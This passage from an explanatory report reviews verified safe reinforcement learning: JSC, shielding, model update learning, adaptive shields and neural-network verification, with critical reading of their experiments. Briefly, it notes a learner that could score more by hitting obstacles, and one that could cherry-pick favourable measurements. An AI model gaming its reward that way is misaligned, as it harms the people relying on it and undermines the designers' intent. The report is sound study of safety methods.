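The experiments compared JSC with ordinary Q-learning in a simulator whose states Fulton and Platzer had divided into a finite grid. After training, they ran each policy from every starting state, except those from which even full braking would end in a crash. This left 12,848 starting states, with these outcomes:

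| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The theorem predicts the zeros, because the simulated cars obeyed the model's equations. The zeros confirm that the software does what the proof requires.

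In Fulton and Platzer's table, the JSC policy lost the leading car from 98 per cent of starting states after 1,000 steps, compared with 17 per cent for ordinary learning. This contradicts their statement that JSC also led to "significantly fewer fall-behind states". The policy was safe mostly because it dropped back. It probably did so because dropping back is the only action the rule always allows, and the learner had not learned much.

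Fulton and Platzer are right that JSC followed steadily from more starting states than ordinary learning did. After 1,000 steps it did so from 289 states, a number ordinary learning did not reach even after 100,000 steps. But 289 is only 2 per cent of the total, and training JSC for a hundred times longer raised the share to less than 4 per cent. The ordinary learner is also a weak baseline, since it still crashed from four out of five starting states at the end of training. They call the experiments preliminary and leave better learning algorithms to future work.

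Fulton and Platzer then deliberately broke the accuracy assumption by adding a 5 per cent chance at each step that the gap would suddenly shrink by 2 units. JSC's policies crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states after the three lengths of training, while ordinary learning crashed from more than 10,000 each time. They attribute all the JSC crashes to the injected errors. The theorem gives no protection here, but a car that tends to stay well back has room to absorb such a jump. The low numbers may therefore be due as much to the policy's tendency to keep its distance as to how the algorithm handles errors.

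In a last experiment, Fulton and Platzer changed what the learner aims for when the model fails. They replaced the usual model monitor, which gives only a yes or a no, with a number that measures how far the observed motion is from the model's prediction, and rewarded the learner for reducing it. This was meant to steer the car back to conditions where the proof applies. With errors at 5 per cent of steps, crashing states fell from 3 to 2. At 25 per cent they fell from 18 to 16, and at 50 per cent from 41 to 34 (the conference slides have 24 instead of 34). These reductions are small, and the paper doesn't report how much the counts vary between training runs.

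### Shielding and the claim to be first

Fulton and Platzer presented JSC at the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The same conference included a very similar method, shielding, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues had made public in August 2017 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions, as JSC does, or replaces the learner's choice if it is unsafe.

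The main difference is where the list comes from. Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". Software translates it into an automaton, a diagram of finitely many states with arrows between them. The designer supplies a second automaton that roughly describes the environment. The software then treats the two as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves, and computes the states from which the controller can always stay safe. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game in those states.

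One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Opening the valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game has 602 states, and a desktop computer produced the shield in under a second.

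This automation is an advantage over JSC, which needs someone to write a control rule and prove it safe. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the description. JSC has no such result, and its car-following rule, for example, forbids holding a relative velocity of −4 m/s even when the leading car is a kilometre away. The experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues are also more convincing. In one, a neural network learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, while with one it never crashed and learned faster.

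JSC has the advantage of handling continuous motion directly. One proof of the car-following rule covers every positive A, B and T, whereas a shield needs a finite description of the motion, which someone has to check. In their review, Fulton and Platzer object that the logic behind shielding cannot express the combination of decisions and differential equations. When its model turns out to be wrong, a shield permits every action, as JSC does. In the water-tank game the shield does so permanently, while JSC checks again at each step.

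JSC may have been the first method to carry a theorem prover's proof about differential equations over to a learning program. Fulton and Platzer make a broader claim, listing it as "the first approach toward provably safe Reinforcement Learning", which is wrong if taken literally. Alshiekh and colleagues cite work from 2015 and 2016 that had already combined formal guarantees with reinforcement learning, and Fulton and Platzer's own review cites 2012 work on safe online learning for a quadrotor drone.

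Platzer now treats JSC as a form of shielding. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote without FLI funding, generalises JSC to shields that become less strict as the system gathers measurements. The paper's case studies required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X completed 27 with little or no help, and an experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour.

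Feng and colleagues also measured how much caution lowers a learner's score. In their simplified version of ACAS X, an unshielded learner averaged 987 collisions during training and 25 in later tests. Learners with shields had none. A shield with fixed assumptions about the other aircraft reduced the average score from 6.7 to 4.5, but with a shield that updated its assumptions in flight, the average was 6.6.

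## What happens when the model is wrong or the controller is a neural network?

JSC's guarantee lapses when the observed motion stops fitting the model, which is when a car may need it most. The learner may then take any action, and JSC can at most reward it for returning to what the model predicts. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write that this seems to work for small, occasional errors but is "not a particularly principled approach".

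### Several models at once

A more principled answer is to start with several models. Fulton and Platzer sketched this idea, model update learning, in their 2018 review. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out in full. The system begins with a list M of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor (CM) and model monitor (MM). The learning loop from JSC changes in two places:

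```
remove from M every model m for which MMₘ(prev, act, curr) fails
act := choose from the actions that pass CMₘ for every m still in M
```

Suppose the car on the straight road has brakes that slow it by either 5 or 4 m/s², and nobody knows which. It is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the obstacle. To accelerate safely for half a second, it would need a gap of 54.35 metres with the stronger brakes and 65.4 metres with the weaker ones. Since it might have the weaker ones, it has to brake. Half a second later the sensors show 17.5 m/s. Weak brakes would have left it at 18 m/s, so the system drops that model. The gap is now 50.6 metres. The car may speed up, because it needs only 43.2 metres under the remaining model, compared with 51.8 under the discarded one.

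A single model that allowed for either braking strength would also have been safe, but the car would always have had to drive cautiously enough for the worse of the two.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state if one model on the initial list is accurate. The accurate model always passes its own check, so the algorithm never removes it. Every action therefore has to pass that model's controller monitor, and the safety argument for JSC applies. Wrong models can make the car more cautious than necessary without making it less safe.

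The theorem also assumes that some action is always allowed under every remaining model. Braking meets this condition on the straight road, but if one model required a swerve to the left and another a swerve to the right, no action would pass. A longer list of models is more likely to include the true one, but it leaves the system fewer options. A single false alarm permanently removes the accurate model, so false alarms matter more than in JSC, where the restriction can return after one. If observation rules out every model, any action trivially passes the test, and the learner is as unrestricted as in JSC.

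An "active" version of the algorithm chooses safe actions that would rule out a model when it can. Accelerating, for instance, doesn't help distinguish between models of the brakes. This approach works in the long run if, in every state, there is some safe action that can rule out any given wrong model. Otherwise, a poorly chosen action can use up the only chance to identify the right one. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, the controller may set x to 0 or 1 once, after which x follows x′ = 0, x′ = 5 or x′ = x. Setting x to 0 separates the second equation from the others, but x stays at 0 under both the first and third. Setting x to 1 would have distinguished all three.

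### Changing a model and its proof together

Writing and proving a dozen models by hand would take far too long. Fulton and Platzer therefore define verification-preserving model updates, which take a model and the tactic that proves it safe, and produce a new model with a tactic that proves the new one. One of these updates adds a disturbance. For the car, it would change the equation for the speed from v′ = a to v′ = a + d, where d can be anything between −D and D. The test for accelerating then has to change too:

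```
before:  o − p  >  vT + AT²/2      +  (v + AT)²/(2B)
after:   o − p  >  vT + (A+D)T²/2  +  (v + (A+D)T)²/(2(B−D))
```

The new test assumes that the disturbance first adds to the car's acceleration and then weakens its braking. With D = 1 m/s², the car at 20 m/s needs a gap of 68.2 metres before it may accelerate, up from 54.35 metres. The proof's invariant changes in the same way, from o − p > v²/(2B) to o − p > v²/(2(B−D)). KeYmaera X can check the resulting proof like any other, so a faulty update cannot make an unsafe model appear to be proven safe.

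Other updates replace an unknown constant with a measured value or a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle. Another learns linear differential equations from recorded data and constructs a controller and a proof for them. Fulton and Platzer expect designers to apply most updates in advance, because finding the new proofs takes a lot of computing.

This weakens the key assumption without removing it. The designers no longer have to write down the accurate model, but they must supply a starting model and a set of updates that lead to the accurate one. For example, if a car's designers never considered ice, the guarantee does not cover driving on ice.

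Fulton and Platzer tested the method on adaptive cruise control. The simulator multiplied the car's acceleration by an unknown factor that stayed fixed throughout each training episode. Over 1,000 episodes, JSC crashed 204 times, while model update learning never crashed and collected more reward. The comparison favoured the new method, because its list contained the true model and JSC used a single model that was usually wrong. Still, the result shows how much a good list can help. In a second test, where a car crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the method restores the full list whenever the car starts a new task.

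The FLI grant, which helped to fund the 2018 review, therefore supported the beginning of this work. The 2019 paper names only DARPA.

### From a monitor to machine code

For these experiments, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's output into Python, and an error in that translation would mean the proof no longer applied to the running code. As a remedy, they point to *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018), a pipeline from Platzer's group that turns a proven model into machine code, with a proof for each step. The resulting program runs alongside an unverified controller and overrides it with a safe fallback when the controller proposes an action the model forbids.

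Arithmetic is one of the main obstacles because hybrid programs use exact real numbers, while processors round them. A processor may therefore evaluate a false comparison as true. VeriPhy stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and accepts an action only if the test holds for every value in between. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, then translates the program.

Bohrer and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and up to 0.22 seconds between decisions. The robot can travel 5.5 cm in that time, so the model allows it to keep driving only if the obstacle is at least that far away. They gave it a faulty controller that speeds up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm short of it. The guarantee still depends on some unproven parts, including the arithmetic solvers,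 a hand-written parser and the separation of the faulty controller's memory from the monitor's.

The grant's second-year plans included generating code from verified controllers, but Bohrer and colleagues do not list FLI among their funders. They credit the NSF, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, DARPA and two fellowship programmes.

### Measuring the world while acting in it

Model update learning needs a finite list of candidate models, which is a problem when quantities vary continuously. It also discards a model after a single contradiction, which is a problem when sensors are noisy. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues address both problems. Their models contain unknown quantities, and the shield relies on bounds for these quantities, which it improves using measurements.

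In one example, a train has to stop before a fixed point on a track whose slope nobody has mapped. The slope adds an unknown acceleration f(x) at position x. The designer assumes a worst case for f and a limit k on how much it can change per metre. A measurement at an earlier position xᵢ then says something about the present one:

```
f(x)  ≤  measured value at xᵢ  +  k·|x − xᵢ|  +  measurement error
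```

If the train measured 0.1 m/s² fifty metres ago and k is 0.001, the slope now adds at most 0.15 m/s², plus the error. As the train moves on, the bound loosens and the shield becomes stricter until the next measurement.

The error has no upper limit, so the shield has a small probability of being wrong. If the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s², a margin of 0.095 m/s² is enough in all but one case in a million. Averaging 25 measurements reduces the margin to 0.019 m/s², but includes older measurements taken further away. The best compromise depends on the track, so Feng and colleagues let the system learn it. Each new estimate uses up part of a fixed "safety budget", the total probability of failure that the designer will tolerate. When the budget runs out, the system keeps its existing estimates and stops making new ones.

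A learner could take ten measurements and keep only the most convenient one. The shield prevents this by requiring the learner to choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values, and by using each measurement in only one decision cycle. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, a whole run stays safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget. In most of their experiments, the budget was one in ten million per episode, which adds up to at most one in a thousand over 10,000 episodes.

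Apart from the ACAS X study, their simulations gave these results, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crossing one hill repeatedly | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, good sensor | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
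| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash. The bridge task shows most clearly why a shield should adapt. The robot has to cross a river but isn't given the bridge's location, and its lamp has a short range. A fixed shield never lets it cross, because no crossing point is known to be safe. With an adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until the lamp revealed the bridge.

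The shield slowed training by less than 15 per cent. Its guarantee still holds only if the designer is right about the worst case, the limit k and the type of sensor error. These assumptions are weaker than assuming an exact model, and engineers can check some of them against data.

### Testing a neural network before it drives

All of these methods monitor the controller while it runs. Engineers could instead prove in advance that a trained neural network never outputs an action the monitor would reject. The network could then drive without a filter, which would help where no obvious fallback exists. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) tried this on a highway-driving problem posed for the ABZ 2025 conference.

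They first proved that a model of two cars in one lane is safe for any length of trip. The car behind must stay far enough back to stop short of the other if both brake, even if its own brakes are weak and the other car's are strong. At 30 m/s, for example, a car that can count on only 3 m/s² of braking needs 150 metres to stop, while one that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90. The difference is 60 metres, and the rule adds a car's length.

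The network reads the positions and speeds of the cars and gives a score to each of three actions: brake, hold speed or accelerate. The car takes the action with the highest score. The condition to prove is

```
the state satisfies the invariant  →  the chosen action passes the controller monitor
```

A tool called NCubeV analyses the network mathematically for all such states. It either proves that the network meets the condition or returns every region of inputs where it doesn't.

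The networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. Their "brake" command lowered the target speed by one step, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 would speed up to 15 when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained their own network. After 3.6 hours, NCubeV returned 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

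In a separate test, the network started from 1,000 randomly chosen safe points behind a car that braked hard, and it crashed 996 times. With a runtime monitor or a JSC shield it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. Prebet and colleagues trace the failures mainly to the simulator, where cars in front seldom brake hard and the network's own brakes always work at full strength, so the network had little chance to learn about the worst case.

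A second, smaller network, trained with frequent emergency stops, completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from these led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. A few starting points led to a crash even when the car braked, which the proof rules out. Those crashes occurred because the simulator calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse.

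Neither network passed, so both would still need a filter. The second network's result is still a strong argument for verification, because a thousand clean test runs had not revealed the problem. The study also shows how easily a proof's model can fail to match the environment. The simulator departed from the model so often that an ordinary model monitor would have switched JSC off in most situations, so Prebet and colleagues replaced that monitor with a looser check of whether the state was inside the invariant. The zero crashes with JSC are therefore good experimental evidence, but the original theorem does not fully cover them. The work had German funding and none from FLI.

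### Knowing where the obstacle is

Every formula so far assumes that the obstacle's position is known, but a real car has to estimate it from camera images, laser scans or radar. Small errors are manageable. If the measured gap is 56 metres and may be off by 2, the car can treat it as 54 and not accelerate. A vision system that misses a pedestrian is a harder problem. To prove that this never happens, engineers would first need to define correct perception mathematically, which Fulton and Platzer called an open problem in 2018.

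Fulton and colleagues made a first attempt with the video game Road Runner. Their program located the dangerous objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, then passed the positions to a safety monitor. They left open how to show that the picture matching was reliable.

Fulton also worked on a fuller version, *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The researchers trained an object detector on artificial images, made by pasting one picture of each dangerous object onto a background at different places and angles. The detector only has to find objects that matter for safety. The learner still receives the whole image, so it can optimize for rewards that the safety model leaves out. When the learner proposes an unsafe action, the system picks a safe one at random.

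In four simple simulated environments, a standard learning algorithm called PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training. The same algorithm with the detector and monitor took none. Its reward was about the same in three environments and much higher in the fourth, cruise control (967 versus 529). In one environment, the learner could earn more points by hitting obstacles, because it was rewarded for cleaning up and collisions created more mess to clean.

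The safety theorem behind these results assumes that the detector locates every relevant object to within a known distance. This assumption is plausible for a few simple shapes on a plain background, but much harder to justify for a street at dusk.

The two 2025 papers do not close this gap. Feng and colleagues allow for noisy measurements of unknown quantities, but their shield still receives the train's position and speed directly. The highway network receives the other cars' positions as numbers. Fulton and colleagues suggested proving more modest properties of a vision system, such as that an object does not vanish from one frame to the next. They noted that this would need new tools. Provers like KeYmaera X can model change over time but handle only a few variables, while the tools for image networks handle many inputs but do not model change over time.
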